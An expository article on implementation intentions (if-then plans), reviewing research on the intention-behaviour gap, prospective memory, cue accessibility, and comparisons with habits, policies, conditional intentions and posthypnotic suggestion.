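# Implementation intentions and plans that wait for a cue

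## Why people fail to act on intentions, and what an if-then plan adds

An implementation intention, also called an if-then plan, specifies a future situation and what the person will do in it, such as "When I have finished breakfast, I will take my pill." The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer described such plans in 1993 as a way for people to carry out intentions they already have. A plan takes a moment to make and has little visible effect until the situation arrives, which may be hours or weeks later. Research on these plans grew out of the observation that people often don't do what they sincerely intend to do.

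### The gap between intending and doing

To measure the gap between intention and action, psychologists usually ask people how strongly they intend to do something, wait, and then record what they did. Gollwitzer (1999) reviewed many such studies in *Implementation Intentions* and reported that intentions explain only 20 to 30 per cent of the variance in behaviour. If some people exercise a lot and others hardly at all, for example, differences in what they intended account for less than a third of that variation. Past behaviour was commonly the better predictor. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) give an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and later behaviour across 422 studies. Squaring that correlation gives 28 per cent of the variance, which is within Gollwitzer's range.

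Correlations probably overstate the effect of intentions on behaviour, since people who already exercise also tend to intend to exercise. Experiments avoid this problem by changing people's intentions and then measuring their behaviour. Webb and Sheeran pooled such experiments in 2006. Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015) report in *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* that the experimenters had shifted commitment by 0.66 standard deviations on average. Behaviour shifted about half as much, by 0.36 according to Sheeran and Webb and 0.33 according to Wieber and colleagues.

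The shortfall comes mostly from one group. Sort people by whether they intended to act and whether they acted, and the trouble lies with those who intended to and didn't, whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers". For physical activity they are numerous. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the cross-section*, cite a 2013 analysis in which 46 per cent of the people who intended to be active failed to follow through. (This is a different quantity from unexplained variance. If intentions explain a quarter of the variance, it does not follow that three quarters of intentions fail.)

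Jekauc and colleagues criticise both measures for comparing people with one another at widely spaced moments, whereas intentions rise and fall within the same person from day to day. In one study they cite, 71 per cent of the variance in daily intentions to be active lay within individuals. So some of the "gap" probably comes from people changing their minds after they filled in the questionnaire, rather than failing to act on an intention they still held.

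Many real failures remain, and Sheeran and Webb sort them by when they occur. Before starting, people forget, miss the right moment, or neglect a preparatory step such as buying condoms. Later, distractions and bad habits interfere, and some people give up before the end. People can forget an intention within seconds. In a 2003 experiment by Einstein and colleagues, 8 per cent of healthy young participants forgot an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24 per cent did so when they had to divide their attention.

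In the handbook chapter *Implementation Intentions*, Prestwich and colleagues (2015) distinguish forgetting an intention from reprioritising, where a person remembers the intention but puts something else first, as when a dieter remembers the diet but orders dessert anyway. A reminder would help with forgetting, but it is much less clear that it would help with reprioritising.

### Goal intentions and implementation intentions

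Gollwitzer distinguishes two kinds of intention that people don't usually separate in ordinary speech. A goal intention is a commitment to an outcome or a behaviour, in the form "I intend to reach x". For example, "I intend to take my pill every day" states a goal but leaves open when, where and how. An implementation intention serves a goal intention by specifying those details, in the form "When situation x arises, I will perform response y". The situation is the cue. In the plan "When I finish breakfast, I will take my pill", the cue is the end of breakfast and the response is taking the pill.

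An if-then plan helps people start acting on a goal they already have, rather than giving them a new motive. In *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997) divide the pursuit of a goal into four phases: choosing among wishes, getting ready to act, acting, and looking back on the result. A goal intention ends the choosing, but the person still has to get started, and the paper lists several ways this goes wrong. People can't decide between ways of acting, are too absorbed in something else to notice an opportunity, or notice it and respond too late.

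An if-then plan removes some of that work because the person has already chosen when to act. With only a goal intention to take a pill, they would have to realise, on a busy morning, that now would be a good time, and then choose between taking it now and after the shower.

Gollwitzer's own explanation goes further. He argues that choosing a cue makes a person more ready to notice it, and that joining the cue and response in a single thought links them in memory, so that meeting the cue starts the response without another decision. He calls this strategic automaticity, meaning that a deliberate act of planning makes the later response automatic. Habits also link actions to situations, but they need repetition, whereas he claims that one act of planning is enough.

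Some plans that researchers have called if-then plans don't meet the strict definition in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (2026), which requires a cue that the person can perceive, a response that the person can carry out directly, and a clear link between them. "Going for a run on Thursday at 6pm" doesn't qualify, because the runner has to look at a clock to notice that it is six, and the run depends on earlier steps that the runner can also forget. For someone who eats breakfast, the end of the meal is a cue that is hard to miss. In two studies by Sheeran and Orbell (1999), one lasting two weeks and the other three, people who had decided when and where they would take a daily vitamin pill missed fewer pills than people who only intended to take one each day.

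### The Christmas studies

Gollwitzer and Brandstätter ran two early studies at the University of Munich to test whether plans help. In the first, 111 female students each named two projects they meant to finish over the Christmas break, typically an easy one such as writing to a friend and a difficult one such as writing a term paper. About two thirds said they had already committed themselves to a time and place for getting started. After the break, the students reported what they had finished. They had completed 62 per cent of the difficult projects with a plan and 22 per cent of those without. The difference was small for easy projects, at 84 per cent with a plan and 78 per cent without.

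But nobody had assigned the plans, so the students who made them may already have differed from those who didn't. Students with plans did rate their goals as more important and closer to completion, and they expected fewer obstacles. The association held when Gollwitzer and Brandstätter controlled for each of these ratings in turn, but they couldn't control for differences they hadn't measured.

In one experiment, researchers approached 86 students around a university a week before Christmas and gave them all the same goal: to write a report over the holidays on how they had spent Christmas Eve, and post it back. The researchers chose this task because it was novel and a little awkward, and they expected few people to complete it. Half the students, picked at random, also had to choose when and where they would write during the two days after Christmas Eve, picture that moment, silently commit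 themselves to it, and note the time and place on the sheet. For example, a student could write "right after church" for the time and "at my father's desk" for the place.

Of the planners, 71 per cent wrote the report in time, compared with 32 per cent of the controls. Gollwitzer later rounded these figures to three quarters and one third. Planners wrote on average 2.3 days after Christmas Eve, and controls 7.7 days after. The postmarks, which are harder to falsify than handwritten dates, are consistent with this. Ten of the twelve planners who met the deadline wrote on the day they had chosen.

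These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover only 36 of the 86 students. Only 39 sent a report, and three of those left off the code that would have identified their group. The 71 per cent is 12 of 17 planners, and the 32 per cent is 6 of 19 controls. If every missing report is counted as a failure, with about 43 students in each group, the rates fall to 28 per cent for planners and 14 per cent for controls. The planners' rate is still double, but with numbers this small, a difference of that size would turn up about one time in nine even if planning did nothing. The original comparison also includes only students who chose to reply, so random assignment gives less protection against other differences between the groups.

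The extra instruction may also have helped in other ways. It reminded the planners of the two-day window, and some controls may have been less clear about the deadline. Gollwitzer and Brandstätter suggested that later control groups should also have to put situations and actions into words, so that the groups would differ only in whether they linked the two.

The experiment is better evidence about when people act than about whether they act at all. Planners did not send back significantly more reports than controls, and their reports were shorter (183 words on average, against 258), which doesn't suggest greater enthusiasm. But they wrote sooner, and mostly when they had said they would.

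### The same event in the memory laboratory

Memory researchers came to the problem separately, by studying prospective memory, which is remembering to carry out an intended action at a later moment while busy with something else. This is difficult because nobody prompts the person to remember. When a doctor asks "Which pill are you taking?", the patient searches their memory for the answer. When the pill is due at the end of breakfast, nobody asks about it, and the patient has only an empty plate as a reminder and is thinking about work.

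To act on an intention, a person has to know what to do and when, and also has to think of it at that moment. People can know the plan and still fail to think of it in time. For example, someone who forgot to take a pill at eight may be able to say at noon exactly what they had meant to do.

There was little research on this before 1990. Dismukes (2010), in *Remembrance of Things Future*, counts only a few papers, mostly on simulated everyday errands, such as reminding the experimenter to make a telephone call at the end of the session. Such errands are realistic but hard to control. Einstein and McDaniel (1990), in *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory*, replaced them with a task that has been the standard since.

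The participant first learns an ongoing task, such as memorising and recalling short lists of words. The experimenter then asks them to press a certain key if a certain word ever appears. In an example from Smith (2011), in *Prospective Memory*, the word is "rake". Some unrelated work usually follows, so that the participant stops rehearsing the request. Then the ongoing task begins, and the experimenter does not mention the key again. Most of the words are irrelevant, but occasionally "rake" appears, and the participant either presses the key or carries on with the list.

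Einstein and McDaniel built the task to study ageing. They expected older people to do much worse, on the theory that age mainly impairs the kind of remembering that people have to start for themselves. In two experiments, the older participants did worse on ordinary memory tests but not at pressing the key. This suggested that remembering to act differs from ordinary memory. It did not settle whether age impairs remembering to act, and nine years later Gollwitzer still described prospective memory as a problem for the elderly.

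Motivation researchers had been counting finished projects and memory researchers had been counting key presses, but both were studying what happens when a person who formed an intention earlier meets the cue while doing something else. Gollwitzer and Brandstätter noted this overlap in 1997 and described the if-then plan as a kind of internal memory aid, unusual in that it needs no rehearsal. They described memory researchers as holding that the cue brings the intention back to mind and the person then consciously carries it out, whereas they themselves held that the cue sets off the action directly.

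Researchers have since combined the two approaches by giving some participants an if-then plan before the laboratory task. Planning appears to help, and Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2025), in *Psychology of Planning*, include prospective memory among the abilities it can improve. Wieber and colleagues list a meta-analysis with the same result, but in it the plans were also associated with slower responses on the ongoing task, which counts against the view that holding such a plan takes no effort.

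The combined experiments make a narrower comparison than the Christmas studies. The instruction "Press this key when you see 'rake'" already includes a cue and a response, so even the control group has something close to an if-then plan. The experiments therefore compare people who have only heard the plan with people who have deliberately repeated or pictured it. Pressing the key also serves none of the participants' own goals, unlike taking the pill.

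Between them, the two lines of research address three questions about a plan like the one for the pill.

When someone plans to take a pill after breakfast, finishing breakfast may make them reach for the pill box automatically, as Gollwitzer's account implies, or it may only remind them of the pill and leave them to decide whether to take it.

Before the cue appears, a person who intends to take a pill might partly watch for the cue all morning, which psychologists call monitoring, or might not think of the pill until the cue brings it to mind. These look the same from the outside, but monitoring takes effort, so it should slow down whatever else the person is doing. That is why, as Smith describes, researchers began to closely time the ongoing task, which they had designed only as background.

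If a doctor stops a prescription, a patient who had planned to take the pill after breakfast may still reach for the pill box when breakfast ends. Memory researchers call this a commission error, which means performing an intended action after completing or cancelling the intention. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors* that if-then plans may make such errors more likely, because the link between cue and action that helped the patient remember the pill may remain.

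## How an if-then plan differs from a habit, a policy and a posthypnotic suggestion

A patient who reaches for the pill box weeks after the doctor stopped the prescription looks like someone acting from habit. The same movement could also come from a leftover plan, from a general rule about taking medicine, or even from a hypnotist's instruction that the patient has forgotten. Five features together separate the if-then plan from its neighbours:

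- One decision installs it, without practice.
- It names a cue and a response.
- It serves a goal that the person already has.
- It can wait unattended, so the person need do nothing about it until the cue arrives.
- The person can revoke it by changing their mind.

The list describes a plan that works as intended. In practice, holding a plan may take some effort, and the person may still respond involuntarily to the cue after cancelling the plan.

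### Habits

Gollwitzer has called if-then plans "instant habits" because he expects them to work like habits without the repetition. In *Implementation Intentions*, he describes planning as "passing the control of one's behavior on to the environment" and adds that mental rehearsal should further strengthen the link between cue and response.

Aarts and Dijksterhuis compared planning with repetition in experiments with students in 2000. They activated a travel goal, such as having to attend a lecture at the university, and measured how quickly students responded to the word "bicycle". Regular cyclists responded faster than other students, but only when the experimenters had first activated the goal. In a further experiment, some students planned how they would make such trips, and planning appeared to mimic the effect of habit. This gives limited support to the "instant" part of Gollwitzer's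 phrase, because the experiment only measured reactions to a word shortly after planning. It does not show that a plan gets people cycling months later, as a habit does.

For Aarts and Dijksterhuis, a situation calls up a habitual action because the person has a goal that the action serves. Verplanken and Aarts, in *Habit, Attitude, and Planned Behaviour*, likewise count "goal-directed automaticity" among the basic features of habits, along with dependence on a constant situation. Researchers who study learning often mean nearly the opposite by "habit": a response that continues after its result has lost its value. They test for it by teaching people to earn a reward, making the reward worthless, and checking whether people still respond.

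Van Timmeren and de Wit (2023), in *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity*, applied this stricter idea to if-then plans. Participants who had made plans did worse on the test in general. Van Timmeren and de Wit suggest that the plans had interfered with learning which outcome followed which cue, rather than creating habits. Someone who doesn't know which outcome a response produces can't adjust when that outcome's value changes, whether or not they have formed a habit. They conclude that plans may make action faster but less flexible, and they advise caution when people don't yet know what their actions lead to.

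The term "instant habit" fits an if-then plan reasonably well if a habit is an action that a goal and a situation readily call up, but the fit is doubtful if a habit is an action that no longer depends on its goal. Papies et al. (2009), in *Planning is for doing*, also question the comparison, proposing that consciously planning an action does more than create an association between cue and behaviour. If they are right, training someone to associate breakfast with taking a pill would not have all the effects of a plan to take the pill at breakfast.

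The clearest difference is still that a habit can grow without anyone deciding to have it, whereas a plan begins with a decision. The philosopher Alfred Mele has used this fact in a dispute over whether conscious intentions affect what people do. Some psychologists argue that they don't. Daniel Wegner, for example, compared the experience of willing an action to a compass reading, which shows a boat's course but does not steer it. In a passage from his book *Free*, quoted in the blog post *Free Intentions*, Mele replies that in research on implementation intentions, people who consciously decide when and where to act are more likely to do so.

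Gollwitzer reviews an experiment with hospital patients withdrawing from opiates, all of whom intended to write a short curriculum vitae before five in the afternoon. Half planned when and where they would write it, and the others planned when they would eat lunch and where they would sit. By five, 80 per cent of the patients who had planned the writing had handed in a curriculum vitae, and none of the others had. Both groups had made a conscious plan, so the content of the plan seems to have mattered.

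A defender of Wegner can reply that this doesn't address his claim, which was about the feeling of willing an action. Wegner accepted that the feeling often goes along with real mental causes. The experiment also can't separate the conscious decision from the brain activity beneath it, because the instruction to plan changes both. Separating them would require comparing people who planned consciously with people who somehow made the same plan without being aware of it. A reviewer of Mele's earlier book, *Effective Intentions*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found it a valuable corrective but doubted that it would move his opponents.

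Even if Mele is right, consciousness has an odd role in Gollwitzer's theory, since the conscious decision that leads to the action is made in advance, perhaps days before.

### Policies and conditional intentions

Philosophers have mostly asked what a plan commits a person to, and less often how it produces the action. Michael Bratman, whose account of planning is the standard starting point, asks why we bother with intentions for the future when we could "cross our bridges when we come to them". Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons. People often have too little time to think at the moment of action, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

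His example is a flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Once he has decided on the flight, he has to find a way to the airport. He needn't consider an afternoon limousine, because he already plans to meet a friend then. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting. Each plan settles one question, raises others and rules out some of the answers. If he decides to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one.

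For this to work, people have to stick to most of their plans without reconsidering them. Suppose someone has decided on the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. They might choose the concert if they thought it through again, but reconsidering takes effort and may upset other arrangements, so it can be reasonable to go in anyway. Bratman adds that people rarely decide whether to reconsider. They rely on habits of noticing when something has changed enough to matter.

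Bratman and Gollwitzer agree that a planner typically acts without a fresh decision, but they explain this differently. For Bratman, the planner treats the question of whether to act as settled, though they could reopen it. Gollwitzer's explanation is that a link in memory starts the action when the cue appears. A planner could treat the question as settled without having such a link.

A policy is an intention for a recurring kind of situation, such as never lending money to friends. The if-then plan to take a pill after breakfast every day is also a policy, so the two categories overlap. But many policies have no cue that a person can simply notice. Someone who doesn't lend to friends still has to judge whether an old colleague counts as a friend, and whether paying for dinner counts as a loan. An if-then plan is meant to remove the need for that judgement at the moment of action.

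Philosophers discuss the if-then form under the name of conditional intentions. *Conditional Intentions* (Ferrero, 2009) takes its examples from Mozart's *Don Giovanni*. "If Don Giovanni invites the statue to dinner, the statue will dine with him" could mean that an invitation would lead the statue to form an intention, or that the statue already intends to dine if invited. Only the second is a conditional intention. An if-then plan is also of this second kind, because the person decides before the cue arrives.

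Ferrero then distinguishes two functions of an "if". Donna Elvira vows to tear Don Giovanni's heart out if she finds him and if he does not return to her. The first condition makes the act possible, and the second limits the circumstances in which she means to do it. The cue in an if-then plan often just sets the time to act. The end of breakfast, for example, doesn't serve either function well, because the patient could take the pill before breakfast and doesn't mean to skip it on days without breakfast.

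On a simple logical reading, "if I finish breakfast, I will take my pill" is true on any day when the cue never comes, so a patient who skips breakfast has kept to the plan. Ferrero rejects this reading of intentions. A nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if the patient is still alive does not carry out that intention by killing him. Ferrero argues that when the condition can no longer arise, the intention is moot, neither fulfilled nor broken, and the person has to decide again what to do. For the patient who skips breakfast, the plan is moot but the goal intention still stands, so the patient needs another time to take the pill. An if-then plan can therefore fail to achieve its goal even when the person has forgotten nothing.

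Ferrero also argues that such an intention is already in force before its condition holds. Someone who intends to take a pill after breakfast tomorrow already has to make sure there are pills in the house, and shouldn't make other plans that would get in the way. Some other conditional acts don't take effect until their condition holds. For example, "If I have hurt your feelings, I apologise" is no apology if nobody was hurt. Sometimes an intention requires no preparation. Ferrero calls such intentions "practically idle" and says they only look suspended because meeting their requirements happens to take no effort.

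Idle intentions, which wait without any action under way, are a problem for philosophers who hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of intending to read a book tonight if there is nothing on the radio. It is hard to name any action that this person has already begun. The entry also mentions a plan to blink at three tomorrow, which needs no preparatory steps. Intentions therefore commonly wait unattended, so this feature alone doesn't distinguish if-then plans.

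The philosopher Kirk Ludwig disagrees with Ferrero about where the condition belongs. Ferrero says that on his own view the person is committed to acting-in-that-condition, while on Ludwig's they are committed to acting on finding out that the condition holds. Ludwig replies that a reason for an intention should not be read into what the person intends. If-then plans give some support to each side. If a patient finishes breakfast without noticing and leaves the pill in its box, psychologists count that as a failure, which fits Ferrero's view. But they explain successes by the person noticing the cue, which is closer to Ludwig's.

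Neither Ferrero nor Bratman treats a plan as permanently binding. In *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions* (2016), Ferrero writes that it is in principle always possible to give up an intention. Bratman requires a person to reconsider a plan if they come to believe they can't carry it out.

### Plans that one expects to have no reason to carry out

If a person can always drop a plan, it is unclear whether they can make one that they already expect to drop. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) tests this with a case in which a billionaire offers someone a vial of toxin that would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. They will receive a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. They don't have to drink it, and they would have the money before the time came to do so.

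Kavka argues that the money isn't easy to win. By the afternoon it will have arrived or it won't, and drinking will only bring a day of pain. The person can foresee this at midnight. If nobody can intend to do something they are sure they will have no reason to do, and good reason not to do, then the person can't form the intention.

Kavka disputes that last step. The million dollars is a reason to have the intention, but it gives no reason to drink, and an intention to drink seems to need reasons for drinking. The step looks plausible because people will do almost anything for a large enough reward, and intending seems easier than doing.

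An if-then plan does not seem to offer a way round the puzzle. The person could resolve at midnight, "If the clock strikes three, I will drink the vial." If the cue starts the response without a further decision, it shouldn't matter that there is no reason to drink at three. But the person still has to mean it at midnight, and they could say the sentence without committing to it. The response would also have to continue as they picked up the vial, when they would have every motive to put it down. Bratman's kind of stability doesn't help either, because avoiding a day of pain is plainly worth a moment's reconsideration, and the person knows that in advance.

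Kavka's puzzle therefore bears on the requirement that a plan serve a goal. People can recite an if-then sentence about anything, but if Kavka is right, they can't turn every such sentence into a plan. He also rules out some tricks, such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention. He needs this rule because a hypnotist might be able to install a response the person has no reason of their own to carry out.

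### Posthypnotic suggestion

In a posthypnotic suggestion, a hypnotist tells a hypnotised person to do something after the hypnosis has ended, usually when a certain signal occurs. The hypnotist often adds that the person will forget being told. If the suggestion works, it has a cue and a response, is formed in a single moment, and can wait without the person knowing it is there. These features make it harder to distinguish from an if-then plan than a habit or a policy is.

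Traditional accounts described the response to a posthypnotic suggestion as nearly automatic and outside the person's control. Seymour Fisher challenged this view in 1954. He told 13 hypnotised people that they would scratch their right ear every time they heard the word "psychology", and they did so when he tested them. Then an associate came in, the conversation turned informal, and someone used the word in passing. This time, nine of them did not scratch. When Fisher made it seem that the experiment had resumed, seven of the nine started scratching again. They seemed to be doing what they thought the hypnotist expected.

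Orne, Sheehan and Evans (1968), in *Occurrence of posthypnotic behavior outside the experimental setting*, suggested another explanation. Taken literally, Fisher's instruction to scratch their ears applied for the rest of people's lives, so a sensible person would assume that it applied only during the experiment. The researchers therefore set a time limit and gave people a reason for it. They told 17 highly hypnotisable students that for the next 48 hours their right hand would rise to touch their forehead whenever they heard the word "experiment", and arranged to see them again the next day.

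The real test took place in the waiting room, where the receptionist used the word twice while the students were leaving and once when they came back, asking, for example, whether they were there "for Dr. Sheehan's experiment". Another 14 students, who were very hard to hypnotise, went through the same procedure but were told to fool the hypnotist into thinking they were hypnotised. He did not know who was pretending. These simulators were included to check whether the receptionist seemed to be part of the experiment. If she did, they would respond to her too, because they were trying hard not to be caught.

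Five of the 17 hypnotised students touched their foreheads in the waiting room on both days, and none of the simulators did (p = 0.043). Three simulators responded on the first day only, and two of them later said they had thought someone might be watching. On the second day no simulator responded to the receptionist, but all but one responded moments later when the experimenter used the cue word in conversation in the corridor. The simulators were evidently alert to the hypnotist and had not suspected the receptionist.

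This is decent evidence against pretence, though only for a minority of people chosen for being easy to hypnotise. One weakness is that the receptionist was the only observer in the waiting room and knew which group some of the students belonged to. Orne and colleagues answer that the more deeply hypnotised students tended to respond more there, and that she had no information about depth of hypnosis. Of the six hypnotised students who had followed every suggestion in the sessions, five responded to her at least once and three did so on both days.

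Expectation affected even those six, so their response was not a reflex. All of them responded to the casual use of the word in the corridor, but none did when the experimenter used it again at the end of the session, just as he was about to remove the suggestion.

The simulators show how people behave when they are pretending, but someone can also follow an instruction willingly without pretending. A student who had sincerely agreed, without being hypnotized, to touch their forehead at the word "experiment" might well have done it for the receptionist too. To find out whether hypnosis adds anything, researchers have to compare it with an ordinary request.

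Barnier and McConkey (1998), in *Posthypnotic Responding Away from the Hypnotic Setting*, compared a posthypnotic suggestion with a plain request. In their first experiment, they gave some highly hypnotisable people a posthypnotic suggestion to mail the experimenter one postcard every day, either for a limited time or with no end date. They asked others to do the same, with no end date and no suggestion. The people who were asked sent more postcards than those given the suggestion. The second experiment added simulators, who were told to pretend to be hypnotised, and again included a control group given the plain request. In Cosmic Pancakes' *Amanda Barnier Interview*, Barnier recalls handing each hypnotised person a stack of 150 cards.

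If a posthypnotic suggestion produced an irresistible urge, it should have made people post more cards than a polite request did. But posting a card every day differs from touching one's forehead on hearing a word, because it takes several steps and "every day" gives no particular moment to begin. The result is evidence against a general compulsion to obey, but weaker evidence about whether a specific cue can set off a simple movement.

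Barnier describes the sense of involuntariness in hypnosis as a "break in authorship", in which the response seems to happen to the person. This feeling may not set hypnosis apart from if-then plans, because the plans can add to it. *Weakness of the will* (Gollwitzer, 2014) describes an experiment in which Schweiger Gallo and colleagues added if-then plans to standard hypnotic instructions. Participants responded more strongly to the suggestions, as measured on a word-search task, and felt that they were responding involuntarily even though they had deliberately made a plan.

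*Hypnosis and Adherence to Medical Instructions*, by Carvalho, Mazzoni and colleagues, compares if-then plans with posthypnotic suggestion in two experiments. In the first, highly suggestible people had to take placebo pills, and both methods improved adherence to the instructions. In the second, people of high, medium and low suggestibility had to take their pulse, run in place, and email a report every day. Neither method had a significant overall effect, and the effect of the hypnotic suggestion depended on how suggestible the person was. Posthypnotic suggestion seems to work only for certain people, whereas if-then plans are supposed to work for people in general, though the second experiment didn't show this.

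An if-then plan differs most clearly from a posthypnotic suggestion in the person's access to the instruction. Someone who plans to take a pill after breakfast can say why, and can drop the plan when the doctor stops the prescription. A person who has truly forgotten a hypnotist's instruction can't weigh it against anything. They may still resist the movement when they notice it, and they may stop once the setting changes, as Orne's students did. But they can't revoke the instruction in Bratman and Ferrero's sense, because they don't know it is there.

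| Feature | If-then plan | Habit | Policy | Posthypnotic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision installs it | Yes | No, it needs repetition | Usually | One instruction, from someone else |
| Names a cue and a response | Yes, both specific | Links them, though nobody need have named them | Often only loosely | Usually |
| Serves the person's goal | Yes | Disputed, and depends on the definition of habit | Usually | Disputed; perhaps only the wish to cooperate |
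| Can wait unattended | Yes, though perhaps with some effort | Yes | Yes | Yes, for at least a day in some people |
| The person can revoke it | Yes, though the response may linger | Not by a decision alone | Yes | Doubtful if they have forgotten it; the hypnotist can remove it |

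## The cue: how planning makes a situation easier to notice

A plan that a person has stopped thinking about only helps if they notice the cue when it comes. Gollwitzer argues that planning makes people readier to notice it because choosing one situation, out of the many in which they could act, activates their mental representation of that situation. The representation stays active after they turn to other things, and whatever is active in memory is easy to bring to mind, a property psychologists call accessibility. When the situation arrives, they should therefore recognise it faster than they otherwise would, and it should draw their attention even if they are busy.

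These steps are the first half of his explanation, and the link from cue to response is the second. The link is needed because a patient could notice the end of breakfast at once and still not reach for the pill.

### Hidden figures and unattended words

In the oldest experiment, from 1992, Steller used the Embedded Figures Test, in which people look for a small, simple shape hidden among the lines of a larger drawing. Participants were better at finding the shape if they had made a plan that named it as the cue. Gollwitzer summarises the experiment in *Implementation Intentions* but gives neither the number of participants nor their scores, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was. In a similar experiment in 2004, Webb and Sheeran found that people who had made a plan about the letter F spotted more capital Fs in a text.

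In both experiments, people were already searching for the cue. Gollwitzer makes a stronger claim: he expects the cue to draw attention even when a person is concentrating on something else. To test this, researchers played different words into each ear and asked people to repeat aloud only the words from one side. People normally take in very little from the other ear. Gollwitzer reported in 1996 that people did much worse at repeating the words when those in the ignored ear described the situation in their plan. *Action Control by Implementation Intentions* (Parks-Stamm, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) describes what may be the same experiment and lists it as an unpublished manuscript.

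Achtziger, Bayer and Gollwitzer later published a version of this experiment in *Committing to implementation intentions* (2011). They asked male students to name something they wanted to achieve within three months and to plan when and where they would take five steps towards it. One student wanted to buy a bed, and his cues included the words "salesperson" and "credit card". Each member of the control group judged the layout of a planner's completed questionnaire and copied out the words, so that they were familiar to him too. The next day, everyone did the listening task and also had to press a button whenever a light came on, to stop them from listening to the sounds in the other ear.

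Planners took 1,121 milliseconds on average to repeat a word when one of their cues was playing in the ignored ear, and 1,058 when an unrelated word was playing. Controls took almost the same time in both cases, at 1,040 and 1,034 milliseconds. Planners also made more mistakes when their cues were playing. Afterwards, no participants reported noticing the words from the day before, which suggests the cues slowed the planners down without their knowing why.

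Achtziger and colleagues could analyse only 29 students, a sample they describe as quite small. The slowdown within the planning group is clear, but the difference between planners and controls on the cue words just misses the usual threshold for significance on a two-sided test. The controls also had no goal of their own, and the word "bed" might catch the attention of anyone who wants to buy a bed, even without a plan for when and where to do it. Achtziger and colleagues left out a group with a goal but no plan because they thought that seeing the cue words would lead people to make plans by themselves. The unpublished experiment included such a group, and the cue words disrupted planners more than people who had only a goal.

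In a second experiment, Achtziger and colleagues tested memory instead of attention. They asked 120 students to choose when, where and how they would play two games, from pairs of options such as Monday or Thursday. They then told some students that they were the kind of person who did better by sticking to plans, and others that they did better by staying flexible. Two days later, without warning, they asked half of each group to recall all the options, including the ones they had rejected. Those told to stick to their plans remembered, on average, 4.7 of their chosen options and 3.1 of the rejected ones. Those told to stay flexible remembered 3.7 and 3.3, a difference that was not significant. Both groups had made choices, so preferring an option doesn't by itself explain why people remembered it, and they seem to have needed to take the plan seriously as well.

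### From noticing to acting

Slower speech and better recall show that a cue has become more accessible, but not that this helps anyone reach a goal. In 1999, Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Midden tested whether it does by giving all participants the goal of collecting a free food coupon and asking some to plan when, where and how they would do it. Participants also did a lexical decision task, in which they decided as fast as possible whether a string of letters was a real word. Planners recognised words describing the planned situation faster, and more of them collected the coupon.

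The researchers then used a mediation test to check whether faster recognition of the cue words explained why planners were more likely to collect the coupon. If planning works by making the cue accessible, people who recognised the words faster should have been more likely to collect the coupon, and the planners' advantage should shrink once the analysis accounts for recognition speed. The data fitted these predictions, and Gollwitzer concludes that the benefit of a plan depends greatly on detecting and remembering the cue.

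A mediation test is weaker evidence than the experiment that contains it. The researchers randomly assigned people to make a plan, but they only measured how accessible the cue became. Some participants may have planned more carefully than others, and careful planning could have made them both respond faster to the words and fetch the coupon more often, even if neither caused the other.

Webb and Sheeran (2007), in *How do implementation intentions promote goal attainment?*, tested both parts of Gollwitzer's explanation together. As Parks-Stamm and colleagues describe the task, participants had to respond especially quickly to "avenda", a made-up word that nobody would care about beforehand. Some only familiarised themselves with the word, while others made an if-then plan to respond to it. Planners did better, and two measures independently accounted for their advantage: how accessible "avenda"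 had become and how strongly they associated it with the response. Webb and Sheeran (2008), in *Mechanisms of implementation intention effects*, again found that both measures mattered at once.

The 2008 paper also addresses a rival explanation, that planning helps by strengthening motivation. Webb and Sheeran pooled 66 tests of whether planning makes people more committed to their goal or more confident that they can reach it. The effects on both were negligible. This makes the cue-based explanation more plausible, though the evidence for it still depends on mediators that the researchers measured but did not manipulate.

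### Situations that resemble the cue

If planning activates one particular representation, it matters how closely a real situation has to match that representation. A patient who planned around breakfast at home might or might not think of the pill after breakfast in a hotel.

In *If-then planning*, Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer (2021) describe a study in which Brewster and colleagues tested 139 drivers in a simulator. All the drivers met the same three situations that tend to provoke speeding, such as being stuck behind a slow vehicle. Some had made plans for exactly those situations, some for similar ones, such as being stuck in stationary traffic, and some for different ones, such as traffic lights turning against them. Drivers with exact or similar plans sped less often than a control group that had only read educational messages, but drivers with plans for different situations did not.

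Such spreading helps when the similar situation calls for the same response, but it could cause mistakes when it calls for a different one. Bieleke, Legrand and colleagues, in *More than planned* (2018), examined both cases by asking women to sort shapes with two keys. In the third and most demanding experiment, one key was for empty rectangles and filled triangles, and the other was for filled rectangles and empty triangles. Half the participants planned to press the correct key as quickly as possible when they saw one particular shape, such as an empty square. The others only set the goal of sorting that shape quickly.

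| Shape | Goal only: time and accuracy | If-then plan: time and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The planned shape | 721 ms, 97.3% | 624 ms, 96.2% |
| Similar, same key | 728 ms, 95.2% | 656 ms, 95.5% |
| Similar, other key | 826 ms, 94.3% | 796 ms, 90.5% |
| Different, same key | 845 ms, 90.5% | 816 ms, 83.7% |
| Different, other key | 816 ms, 93.2% | 772 ms, 92.3% |

Planners were faster with the planned shape and with similar shapes that needed the same key. They made more mistakes with similar shapes that needed the other key, and even more with different shapes that needed the planned key. Some of them may have been following a simpler rule, "rectangles on this key, triangles on that one", which gives the wrong answer in exactly those two cases. Haste alone doesn't explain the pattern, because planners were also somewhat faster with the shapes in the last row and almost as accurate.

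Bieleke and colleagues compare these mistakes to slips people make out of habit, such as taking the route to work at the weekend. But the pattern is clear only in the third experiment, which had 80 usable participants. In the first, planners' advantage with the planned shape and with similar ones fell short of significance. In the second, which was smaller and used an easier task, planners weren't significantly faster even with the shape they had planned for.

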